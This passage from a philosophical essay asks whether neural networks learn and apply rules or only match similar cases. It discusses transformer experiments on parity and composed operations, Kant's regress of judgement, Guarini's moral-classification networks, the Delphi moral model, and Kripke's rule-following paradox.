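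|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| One step later | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Two steps later | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

The wrong answer for 111 changes only the middle cell after one step, and errors in that cell don't count in training. After two steps, three cells are wrong, and these errors do count because the patterns that should have produced them are 101, 010 and 101. Answering 1 for 111 removes all three errors. Gradient descent can reach this answer because the network passes on probabilities, which can change gradually.

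Gray also used an equation solver to check whether the visible cells determined the missing outputs. They never did with one step of data, but always did with two.

Gray used a second automaton to test whether networks need the later steps. In this automaton, each cell depends on five cells, and 8 of the 32 patterns were missing. All 10 runs succeeded when the network trained on four steps, but none did when it trained on one. With one step, accuracy on the missing patterns was 63.1 per cent, about the same as the 62.5 per cent that a constant guess would achieve. When the network rounded its outputs to 0 or 1 before passing them on, 1 run in 10 succeeded. Similarity methods are not guaranteed to fail on this automaton, but the comparison suggests that networks relied on the errors at later steps.

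It is worth asking what a network does when a missing case leaves no such trace. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, use the example of three voters who decide by majority. Write each vote as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The majority is then

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

Now suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Many other functions fit the data equally well, including

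(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

The majority formula has degree 3 because its last term multiplies three votes together, while the second formula has degree 2 because it never multiplies more than two. Abbe and colleagues proved that some simple kinds of network learn the function that fits the training cases with the least weight on high-degree terms, and found in experiments that transformers tend to do the same. Here that function is the second formula, which gives +1 when voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, so the motion passes with one vote for and two against.

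The same preference gives the wrong answer for parity. Only one function of degree 2 or less fits the seven visible lines, and its value on the eighth is −7 times the right answer, with values again written as +1 and −1. A network that followed this preference would get the missing line wrong, as the similarity methods do, and would need the later errors to correct it.

### Which runs succeeded

Gray's parity results are very uneven. Each run starts from different random weights and counts as a success if the network gets at least 70 per cent of the missing cases right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

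| Missing pattern | Successes in 50 epochs | Successes in 220 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 010 and 101 | 4 of 10 for each | not repeated |
| 001, 011, 100 and 110 | 0 of 10 for each | 10 of 10 for each |
| 000 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 111 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the 80 shorter runs succeeded. The longer runs, on the six patterns that had always failed, succeeded 47 times out of 60. The best networks got every missing case right.

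In successful networks, accuracy on the missing line stayed near zero until the network got about 85 per cent of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Gray's explanation is that the later errors are informative only once the network handles the visible patterns well. Before that, a mistake about 111 is hard to distinguish from the other mistakes. Success also depended on the number of visible patterns. On the automaton with 32 patterns, all ten runs succeeded with 14 patterns missing and none did with 16.

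Gray reports that, for two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a consistent alternative rule, so good performance on the visible cells did not guarantee that a network had learned parity. The alternative rules are odd if two steps of data determine the answer. One possible reason is that the solver works with zeros and ones in a fixed equation for each cell, while a transformer takes its own probabilities as input and can use the whole row, which gives it more ways to fit the visible cells.

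The successes refute the claim that transformers can judge new cases only by their similarity to old ones, at least if similarity means closeness between the inputs themselves. But the title of Gray's paper is too strong. The networks were never shown the right answer for 111, yet training penalised them when a wrong answer there caused errors in later calculations. A network gets no such indirect correction on a truly new case.

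Another difficulty is that, if the later errors correct the answer for 111, a network could learn the eight lines one by one and never extend a rule from seven of them to the eighth. Gray proves that a single transformer block can compute any rule of this kind, but the construction is a look-up table, with a separate unit to detect each of the eight patterns. By Davies's standard, such a block would have a component for each line and none for parity.

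The trained networks seem more unified than that. In one with a perfect score, a second-layer unit was on average fully active when the parity was odd and inactive when it was even, as we would expect of a common component. Gray removed whole layers to see how accuracy fell, but that is too coarse to test Davies's condition. A proper test would alter only that unit and check whether the answers for all eight patterns changed together.

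### New combinations of known operations

Gray's second experiment is closer to what people usually mean by applying a rule to a new case. It uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, written in binary. XOR, for example, compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ, while OR gives 1 where at least one has a 1. The network receives five numbers and has to work out which two operations connect the first four, then apply the same operations with the fifth.

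In one example, the numbers are 12, 5, 3, 11 and 4. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 5 is 0101, so 12 XOR 5 is 1001, or 9. 9 OR 3 is 11, the fourth number. No other pair of the seven operations gives 11. The network should therefore write that 12 XOR 5 is 9 and that 9 OR 4 is 13, and name the two operations.

Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained networks on 48 of them, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pair. The networks had seen both operations of the test pair in training, but never in that order. They averaged 41.8 per cent accuracy, ranging from 9.2 per cent on the hardest pair to 73.2 per cent on XOR followed by OR. A nearest-neighbour method scored 0 per cent on every pair, and the best kernel method averaged 4.3 per cent and never exceeded 18.2 per cent.

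Networks that had to write out the intermediate results did much better than those that only named the operations. For XOR followed by OR, leaving out the intermediate results cut accuracy from 73.2 to 29.1 per cent. Replacing the usual symbols for the operations with arbitrary letters made little difference, as one would expect, since the networks started with no knowledge of the symbols or the letters.

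To see what the network's answers depended on, Gray took 200 examples of XOR followed by OR and changed some of the numbers. Replacing the third and fourth numbers with ones that fitted a different second operation should change the network's answer about the second operation but not the first. Changing the first two numbers should do the reverse. Across these tests, the network named the new operation in 77 to 100 per cent of cases. When the first two numbers changed, it kept its answer about the second operation in 94 to 100 per cent of cases.

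Davies's account calls for this kind of evidence, though Gray changed the inputs and not the components. It is hard to see how a network could pass this test by recalling similar whole examples. The network seems to have learned something about each operation that it could use in a new combination.

The networks did not fully learn the operations. They were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time on combinations from training, but far less often on most new ones. For comparison, Gray wrote a program that builds a table for each operation from the same training examples and then tries every pair. It scored at least 99.2 per cent on the seven test pairs for which Gray gives its results. The examples therefore contained almost all the information a learner needed, but the networks often failed to extract it. They scored only 28.2 per cent on right shift followed by XOR. A right shift drops the last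 binary digit, so 12 and 13 both become 6. Gray suggests that this lets a network handle the training combinations with only an approximate version of the operation.

These networks have about 180,000 weights, and all their examples follow exact rules. Gray accepts that the experiments show what transformers can do, not what large language models usually do. Ordinary text might make such learning easier, because an early mistake in a proof, a program or a worked calculation can show up in many later steps. But the rules behind most text have exceptions, and a writer can get one step wrong without causing errors later.

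## The view that applying a rule takes judgement that no rule can supply

Applying XOR to two binary digits takes no judgement, because each digit is clearly a 0 or a 1. Most of the rules people live by are harder to apply. A moderator given the rule "Remove abusive comments" knows what to do with an abusive comment, but still has to decide whether "nice work, genius" is one. The website could add a rule that sarcastic praise counts as abuse, but the moderator would then have to decide whether this praise was sarcastic.

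On the judgement account, adding rules would never remove the need for judgement, because recognising which cases fall under a rule takes a capacity separate from knowing the rule.

### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for this in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He distinguishes understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, which tells whether something falls under a given rule. He then considers whether logic could supply general rules for judgement as well. Spelled out, his argument that it could not runs as follows:

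1. Suppose that a person can apply a rule only with the help of a further rule, which says which cases the first one covers.
2. The further rule is itself a rule, so the person needs another one in order to apply it.
3. The same holds for that one, and so on without end.
4. The person would have to get through an endless series of rules before applying the first, and so could never apply any.
5. People do apply rules. At some point, then, they must apply one without a further rule to guide them.

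Kant concludes that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician may know the rules of pathology well enough to teach them and still fail to recognise a disease in a patient. Kant says the same of judges and rulers. He attributes such failures either to a lack of natural talent, which no school can make up for, or to too little practice with examples.

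For Kant, examples sharpen judgement, but they seldom match a rule exactly, and people who rely on them may never grasp the rule in its general form. He calls them the "go-cart" of judgement, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. A trained classifier is in some ways the reverse of Kant's physician. It has practised on a huge number of examples and may recognise most cases correctly without ever being told the rule.

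Kant thought philosophy could specify in advance what a few very basic concepts, such as cause, apply to. For ordinary concepts, he only sketched how recognition works. No single picture of a dog could match every dog, so he supposed that the imagination has a general procedure for picturing a four-footed animal. He called this procedure a schema and described it as a rule whose workings lie hidden "in the depths of the human soul", so his account of how people recognise dogs includes a rule that nobody consults.

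### Finding the rule as well as the case

Kant later distinguished two kinds of judgement in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). *Kant's Theory of Taste* (Allison, 2001) explains that judgement is determining when a person already has the general concept and brings a particular case under it, and reflecting when the person has only the particular case and must find a concept for it. A doctor makes a determining judgement when checking a rash against the known signs of measles, and a reflecting one when seeing several patients with an unfamiliar set of symptoms and beginning to suspect a new disease.

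Scholars disagree about how separate the two kinds of judgement are. Allison argues that even ordinary judgements about experience involve some reflection. Dunn, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment*, holds that all judgement is reflective by nature. Even when the rule is given, a person has to compare it with the case to decide whether it applies. For example, the rule that lying is always wrong does not tell a person which of the things she could say next would be a lie. Dunn thinks that people recognise through feeling whether a case and a rule belong together.

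A classifier seems to do something like each kind of judgement at a different time. During training, the fitting procedure starts from particular cases and finds a pattern that covers them. This resembles reflecting judgement only weakly, because developers choose the categories before training begins. Unlike the doctor who suspects a new disease, a spam filter never has to work out that "spam" would be a useful concept. After training, the weights are fixed and the classifier sorts new inputs into its categories, which resembles determining judgement.

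Schubbach (2019), in *Judging Machines*, proposes thinking of deep networks as machines that judge, and uses Kant's analysis to specify what type of judgement they can make. His main reason is that training establishes what a network does, so nobody can explain or justify its output by pointing to a procedure laid down beforehand. If a tax program refuses a deduction, its developers can point to the line of code responsible and to the law behind that line. If a network labels a scan "tumour", its developers can point to its calculations, but these would have been just as correct with weights that gave the opposite label. Schubbach concludes that such networks need a new form of justification, and uses Kant's theory of knowledge to specify it.

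*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) reaches a related conclusion using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's work on knowing how to do something. According to the paper, deep networks produce know-how, but they are so opaque that they generally do not produce knowledge with a rationale.

Both arguments concern what people can say to justify a network's output, and don't settle how the network produced it. A network would lack a predefined rule whether it compared new scans with old ones or had acquired a rule in training. When researchers can find the acquired rule, as Gray partly did for parity, they also regain some of the justification that Schubbach finds missing.

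### What could end the regress

A vending machine accepts a coin if the coin's size and weight fit its mechanism. It does this without using a rule for recognising euros, or a second rule for applying the first.

Computers are a better test because they do work from written instructions. The film-review classifier's program contains an instruction to compare the score with 0.5. The computer may translate this into simpler instructions, but the translation soon ends. The circuits then carry out the comparison because of how they are wired, without following any further instruction on how to read instructions.

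Kant's regress argument shows that rules must sometimes be applied without consulting another rule, so even a very long rulebook needs something to apply it. The argument doesn't show that this takes insight or talent, since a mechanism would also end the regress. Comparison with stored cases could end it too, as could an implicit rule, which works without anyone having to read it. The argument is therefore compatible with both the similarity account and the acquired-rule account, and even with Kant's own hidden schemata being a kind of machinery.

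A Kantian can reply that the vending machine never applies a rule. On Allison's reading of Kant, a judgement is a claim about an object, and is either true or false. Kant contrasts judgement with association, in which one idea merely brings up another. Smoke may make someone think of fire without her claiming that anything is burning. Likewise, a worn vending machine that accepts a steel washer has made no false claim about the washer. It has made a mistake only by its owner's standard. If applying a rule means making such claims, a mechanism doesn't apply rules, so it doesn't explain how the regress ends.

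This reply seems right about vending machines, but it needs a premise that the regress does not establish. The regress concerns guidance, or how a person gets from a rule to a case, while the reply concerns correctness, or what makes her verdict right or wrong by a standard that she herself is trying to meet. (Wittgenstein and Kripke later made correctness a problem for people as well as machines.) Human brains are presumably mechanisms too, and people make claims. A Kantian who accepts this has to say what a brain or its owner has that a network lacks, and Kant's argument about the physician cannot establish what that is.

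### Moral judgement without principles

In ethics, Kant held that reason supplies a general law and judgement applies it. Some later philosophers think moral judgement works without such a law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes their view as holding that whether an action is right depends on how its relevant features combine in the situation, and that moral principles play no part in determining it. The main motive for this view is that moral principles have exceptions, which often have exceptions too. For example, people should return what they borrow, but not an axe to a neighbour in a murderous rage, unless perhaps he needs it to break down the door of a burning house.

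Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known particularists, denies that there are any true contributory standards. A contributory standard is a principle on which some feature counts for or against an action but can be outweighed by other features. For example, the principle that killing someone counts against an action doesn't imply that killing is always wrong. Dancy rejects even these modest principles because he thinks the same feature can count in favour of one action and against another. That something is fun usually counts in favour of doing it, but the fun of tormenting someone arguably makes the act worse.

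Critics asked Dancy how, if moral features follow no general pattern, anyone can learn right from wrong from a limited number of cases and then judge new ones. He pointed to neural networks, which learn from cases and then handle new ones without being given any principles.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini built networks to test the suggestion. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes one that sorts short descriptions of actions into permissible and impermissible. In each description, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive or a consequence given. For instance, killing to make money is impermissible, while killing in self-defence and to protect the innocent, with many lives saved, is permissible.

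The network receives a description one phrase at a time through eight input units. These feed 24 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. The network is recurrent. Another 24 units serve as a working memory that feeds earlier activity back in, so by the last phrase the hidden units represent the whole case. Their activity levels give each case a position in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini plotted 326 training and test cases in this space and found the permissible ones on one side and the impermissible ones on the other.

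Some of the cases come from a thought experiment that the philosopher Judith Thomson published in 1971. You wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Music lovers kidnapped you to keep him alive. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, then abortion is also permissible when a pregnancy results from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people accept that you may walk away but deny that abortion is permissible in such cases, arguing that disconnecting yourself only allows a death, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained his network to agree with them. When the result was freedom from an imposed burden, the network was supposed to classify allowing someone to die as permissible and killing as impermissible.

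In the case Guarini calls C, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she is spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. Guarini then measured C's distance from the centre of each group of cases using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. With a single dimension, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. C was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

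A network can place a case near the permissible group and still classify it as impermissible. The weights between the input and the hidden units determine where the case lies, but the verdict also depends on the weights between the hidden units and the output. Many permissible training cases had involved escaping an imposed burden, months in bed or an invasion of privacy, so these features drew C towards the permissible group, but the killing outweighed them in the final verdict.

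Guarini takes this as evidence of contributory standards, because features carry weight even when they don't change the verdict, as such standards are supposed to. If he is right, the kind of system that Dancy offered as a model of judgement without principles does contain principles, although nobody stated them. The film-review classifier is a plainer example, since each word of blame lowers its score by the same amount, even when the verdict stays favourable.

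Case C alone is weak evidence for this. It suggests that certain features counted in favour of Jill's action, which Dancy could accept. He denies that they must count the same way in every other case, and hidden units allow the effect of one feature to depend on the others. A more direct test would add one feature to many different cases and check whether it always moved them in the same direction. The choice of distance measure also matters, because more cases count as near to a widely spread group. Guarini's descriptions also draw on a limited range of motives and consequences. If whoever labelled them gave each feature the same weight in every case, the network would tend to learn constant weights, whether or not human moral judgement works that way.

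Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) also gives an argument that does not depend on where one case lies. Moral cases resemble one another to different degrees, and Guarini doubts that Dancy's view can explain this. Contributory standards can explain it, because each describes one respect in which cases may be alike. He requires the standards to be short and simple enough for a person to survey.

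### Why changing a verdict was harder than reaching one

Guarini's first simulations, in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), found that a network might classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more of a problem. His later paper helps to explain the difference.

Suppose someone thinks abortion is impermissible even after rape, then hears the violinist argument and sees that the two cases are alike. She has not contradicted herself, because "you may disconnect the violinist" and "abortion is wrong" can both be true. But she accepts that she should treat similar cases the same way unless she can name a difference that matters. She can't think of one, so she changes her verdict.

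Guarini suggests that a person may be open to this argument because of something like the position of case C. She may already represent the case as similar to ones she permits, without being aware of it, and the argument brings the similarity to her attention. His network also represents the similarity, but it cannot state a reason, and no part of it compares C's position with C's verdict to detect a mismatch. Guarini thinks a second process would have to use the network's representations to reason about cases.

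A system might avoid this by adjusting all its verdicts at once until they fit together, but the amount of computation could be enormous. Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow a million statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like a third", and that using a full truth table to check whether just 100 of these are consistent would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. For comparison, the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. There may be shortcuts, but nobody could do such a check consciously. When people revise a moral verdict, they think about a handful of cases and the differences between them.

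Particularism therefore fits quick verdicts better than considered revisions. When someone defends a verdict by citing a difference between two cases, others can ask whether that difference matters elsewhere, which is already a question about a contributory standard. Current language models can write out such comparisons before they answer, which Guarini's network could not do. This removes one obstacle to reclassifying cases, but researchers still have to check whether the written comparison affects the verdict.

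### Delphi and the judgements of a crowd

Guarini's network could only process descriptions built from a fixed set of phrases. Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities first released in 2021, gives moral verdicts on everyday situations described in ordinary English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report the most complete results in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They further trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

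The researchers gave Delphi examples instead of principles, partly because principles conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings sets "it is wrong to lie" against "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones", and neither rule determines which should take priority. Delphi seems to handle many exceptions of the sort that particularists emphasise. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

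On held-out cases from the Norm Bank, Delphi's verdicts agreed with the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the examples (at most about 1,700) and 93.2 per cent with all of them. So a thousand times as much data only about halved the errors. Either much of what Delphi needed must already have been in the underlying language model, or most of the cases are easy. The scoring was also lenient in that it treated "good" and "morally neutral" as the same verdict.

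Examples with context were especially useful for training Delphi. A mixture of simple actions, such as "speaking", and actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7 per cent accuracy, while a training set seven times as large with only simple actions gave 87.1 per cent. The researchers also wrote 259 new situations that added context to simple actions. Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also shifted by the right amount.

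Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Delphi with general-purpose language models is out of date, because those models are now several generations old. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with them, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without them. The comparison also favoured Delphi, which had trained on judgements from the same collection as the test.

A model that agrees closely with a crowd also reproduces the crowd's prejudices. To look for them in Delphi, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so Delphi may partly have been treating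 the original statements as descriptions of how the world is. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Which principles Delphi picked up

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, argue that a system which generalises to new situations must have learned some general principles, a claim particularists deny. To find these principles, they gave an early version of Delphi statements from standard psychological questionnaires on morality.

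Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi gave most weight to care, fairness and individual freedom, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. Its answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harm to some people for the greater good. They note that young, liberal, highly educated Westerners tend to have similar priorities, and that such people probably supplied most of the judgements it was trained on.

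Delphi's answers did not always fit this pattern. Although it had rejected harm for the greater good, it accepted pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, along with eight other sacrifices of the same general kind. It rejected both the statement that an action can *never* be wrong if it conforms to tradition and the statement that such an action *may* be wrong. It also classed 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad.

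A particularist might welcome Delphi's different verdicts on the switch and bridge cases, since many people also judge those cases differently. Rejecting both statements about tradition is harder to see as good judgement. Delphi's verdicts on the questionnaires are also not enough to establish that it contains principles. Fraser and colleagues add that people may forgive inconsistency in one another but have reason to expect more consistency from a program, because it works as a policy for everyone it affects.

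### Adding principles back

Jiang and colleagues agree that examples are not enough. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for moral principles in the considered verdicts of many people. He later argued that principles must also be able to correct verdicts, with each revised to fit the other.

Their first remedy was to add examples. They had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. Adding the corrected answers to the training data reduced disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

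The second remedy adds stated rules. The hybrid system splits a description, such as "shooting a bear to save your child", into parts, rephrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". A solver then looks for the final verdict that best fits these partial verdicts and the logical relations between them. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on morally extreme questions that people had written to make Delphi fail, but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

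Kant's problem arises again in this hybrid design. The rule "Do not kill" cannot be applied to a sentence until something has established that the sentence describes a killing. The hybrid leaves this to another trained network, which infers the event's likely causes and effects, such as that someone gets hurt. People can inspect the written rules, but a learned system still finds the features that bring a case under them. The regress ends with this system, which can be wrong about a case even when the rule is good.

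### Whether agreement with people is enough

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems like Delphi would be "unsafe at any accuracy". One of their objections is that Delphi's developers claim only to describe what people think, yet users who get the answer "it's wrong" are being told how to act. Clearer wording would partly answer this objection. "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" is a prediction, which a user could accept while disagreeing with the crowd. Jiang and colleagues do present Delphi as a predictor and say it is not ready to serve as an authority on how to live, but its answers don't include that qualification.

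A second objection, from Talat and colleagues, is to averaging people's moral verdicts. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can come very close because the ox has a weight that the guesses are aiming at, but they deny that moral questions work like this. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a system trained on their verdicts could learn the prejudice as the correct answer. Moral opinion also changes, often because a minority argues against what everyone else believes, and a model fitted to past verdicts takes no part in such arguments.

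They also object that short descriptions leave out too much. People sometimes choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it, and nobody can list in advance which details will matter to a moral decision. Delphi's training data also mix morality with other matters. Delphi, for example, answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

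Greater accuracy would not answer the objection about accountability, though better data might fix the soy milk error. The objection is close to the Kantian reply about vending machines. Talat and colleagues hold that moral judgement belongs to agents who can defend their verdicts, hear objections and take responsibility for the consequences. They would rather have machines with safety features, as cars have seat belts, than machines that issue moral verdicts. A physician who misjudges a case can be asked for her reasons and held responsible for the harm. If Delphi classifies putting ketchup on salad as wrong, a man who does it could complain to the developers, but they did not choose that verdict, and the crowdworkers whose judgements produced it have probably never considered the question.

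## The view that nothing settles which rule is being applied

A man who complains that Delphi is wrong about ketchup assumes that there is a right verdict. People disagree about what makes an ethical verdict right, but the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more basic problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982): what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another? He used addition as his example because nobody disputes that 68 + 57 is 125.

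Suppose a girl has done many sums, but never one with a number as large as 57. A teacher now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he suggests, she used "plus" to mean *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she wants to keep using "plus" as she did before, what makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one?

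The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, that the girl remembers her past perfectly. He doubts only that her word "plus" stood for addition, and he lets her cite any fact about her behaviour, mind or brain to prove that it did. She might reply that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting except that the answer is 5 when either of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way.

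To answer the sceptic, she would need a fact that distinguishes addition from the other functions that agree with it so far. That fact would also have to make 125 the answer she *ought* to give, not just the one she will give. Kripke considered about ten candidates and argued that they all fail. He still found it intolerable to conclude that nobody ever means anything, partly because the sceptic's own words would then mean nothing.

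### The pupil who writes 1004

Kripke found the problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and tests him up to 1000. When the pupil continues "add 2" past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he naturally understands them as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on.

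A better interpretation of the order wouldn't guarantee that the pupil understands it. Wittgenstein uses "interpretation" to mean replacing one expression of a rule with another, and the pupil can misunderstand the replacement too. As with Kant's regress, the explanations have to stop somewhere. Wittgenstein concludes that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it in what they do. A walker who has learned to respond to signposts turns the way one points without interpreting it first. But Wittgenstein adds that her training explains only how she came to turn that way. She goes *by* the signpost only because there is a custom of using signposts. If her own opinion were the only check, thinking she was obeying a rule would be the same as obeying it.

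Philosophers disagree about what this achieves. Kripke thought that Wittgenstein accepted the sceptic's argument and tried to live with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell thinks that Wittgenstein was exposing the sceptic's mistake, which is to assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can determine which actions fit it. Without this assumption, the paradox does not arise. Critics reply that we can still ask what makes 125 the correct answer.

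A trained network doesn't interpret a rule either, since its weights turn an input directly into an output. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) suggests that computer scientists unintentionally proved Wittgenstein right when they stopped trying to write down the rules of language and let machines learn from statistics. This seems fair as a point about how a machine can produce language. But a vending machine also responds without interpreting anything, so responding without interpretation is not enough to count as following a rule.

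### What the weights leave open

A network might learn to add from examples whose numbers have at most twenty digits. Its training set, like the girl's past sums, is finite. The examples fit addition, but they also fit countless functions that differ from addition only when a number has more than twenty digits.

In the earlier example with the nineteen numbers, the difficulty was predicting the answer to a new case. That difficulty doesn't arise here, because anyone who has the weights can run the network on longer numbers and look at the output. If the outputs aren't the correct sums, we could say that the network is adding but makes mistakes with long numbers, or that it perfectly computes a different function, which matches addition only up to twenty digits. The weights and outputs are the same on both descriptions, so the weights don't seem to determine what the network ought to output,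 even though they determine what it will output.

The same is true of categories. If a classifier labels a red ball "apple", it may be misapplying the category of apples or correctly applying the category of round red things. Developers who call this label a mistake must be relying on something besides the weights.

### What the system would answer

One reply to Kripke is that the girl means addition because she would give the sum of any two numbers if asked. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A glass has a disposition to break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

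The first problem is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the girl would die before she finished reading them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass would also break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the very same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the girl might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. Networks can also process only so much text at once. Engineers can often raise this limit, but they have to choose how the network will represent the new positions, and its answers may depend on that choice.

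Mistakes are a second problem. A boy who always forgets to carry says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he adds badly, but if he means whatever function his answers follow, he is computing a different function perfectly. Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers that people give in normal conditions, for example when they are not drunk or exhausted. For a network, normal conditions might mean undamaged hardware, but a network can get long sums wrong on chips that work perfectly. We could call conditions normal only when the network gives the correct sum, but then we would be assuming that addition is the rule it is applying.

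Finally, a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, but the sceptic asked what she *should* say. This difference matters even if dispositions settle which function a physical system computes. Kripke doubted that they could for functions that cover infinitely many cases. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of physical computation avoids Kripke's objection without circularity. But if we read a network's function off its actual outputs, only a hardware fault can make an output a mistake.

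### The simplest rule that fits

Perhaps the girl meant addition because it is simpler than quaddition, which has an exception built into it. Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about which rule she meant, but if there is no fact about which she meant, simplicity cannot create one.

In 1983 David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that quaddition is a less natural thing to mean than addition because its definition contains an "or". Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could apply to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also point out that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing theories about their past behaviour. This second objection doesn't apply to a network, because we don't have to assume that a network knows what it means.

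Another difficulty is that real networks compute untidy functions. The film-review classifier classifies one mixed review differently when it contains a fifth pronoun. The classifier's weight for pronouns is as much a part of it as its weight for words of blame, so we need a reason to say that it really follows a simpler rule, which ignores pronouns, and gets this review wrong. If we dismiss some outputs as mistakes to make the rule simpler, we also need a reason other than simplicity to stop before dismissing every output that doesn't fit a simpler rule.

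### Does correction make a network part of a practice?

In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the girl that settles which rule she is applying. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like mistakes in adding. Saying this is useful because a customer who asks for five apples needs a grocer who uses "five" as she does. A person who has lived alone on an island since birth has nobody to agree with, so whatever seems right to him is right.

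Blackburn objected that communities are finite too, so all the sums that people will ever do also fit some function like quaddition, and there is nobody outside the community to correct it. Kripke can accept this, because he claims only that agreement gives people grounds for saying what someone means, not that it is the missing fact.

Taken literally, this standard counts a pocket calculator as following rules, because it agrees with us about sums more reliably than most people do. Anyone who denies that calculators follow rules needs a further requirement, and correction by other people is an obvious candidate. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, observe that other people continue to hold a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

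Training does involve constant correction, however. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who guides a pupil by agreeing, rejecting and encouraging, and a training program likewise changes a network's behaviour by penalising wrong answers. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that such correction can be enough. In its experiments, artificial agents learned through rewards to signal their own state consistently, though no one gave them a rule for doing so. According to the paper, the reward supplied the practice, and the agents' signals had regular uses and public standards of correctness.

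Fenoglio (2026) defends the opposite view in *Asymmetric Communication*. Fenoglio argues that only people enforce standards of correctness and answer for the consequences, so people can judge a model's output wrong, but the model has not committed itself to anything. Fenoglio thinks greater capability would not change this, because following a norm depends on having a position in a practice, not on ability.

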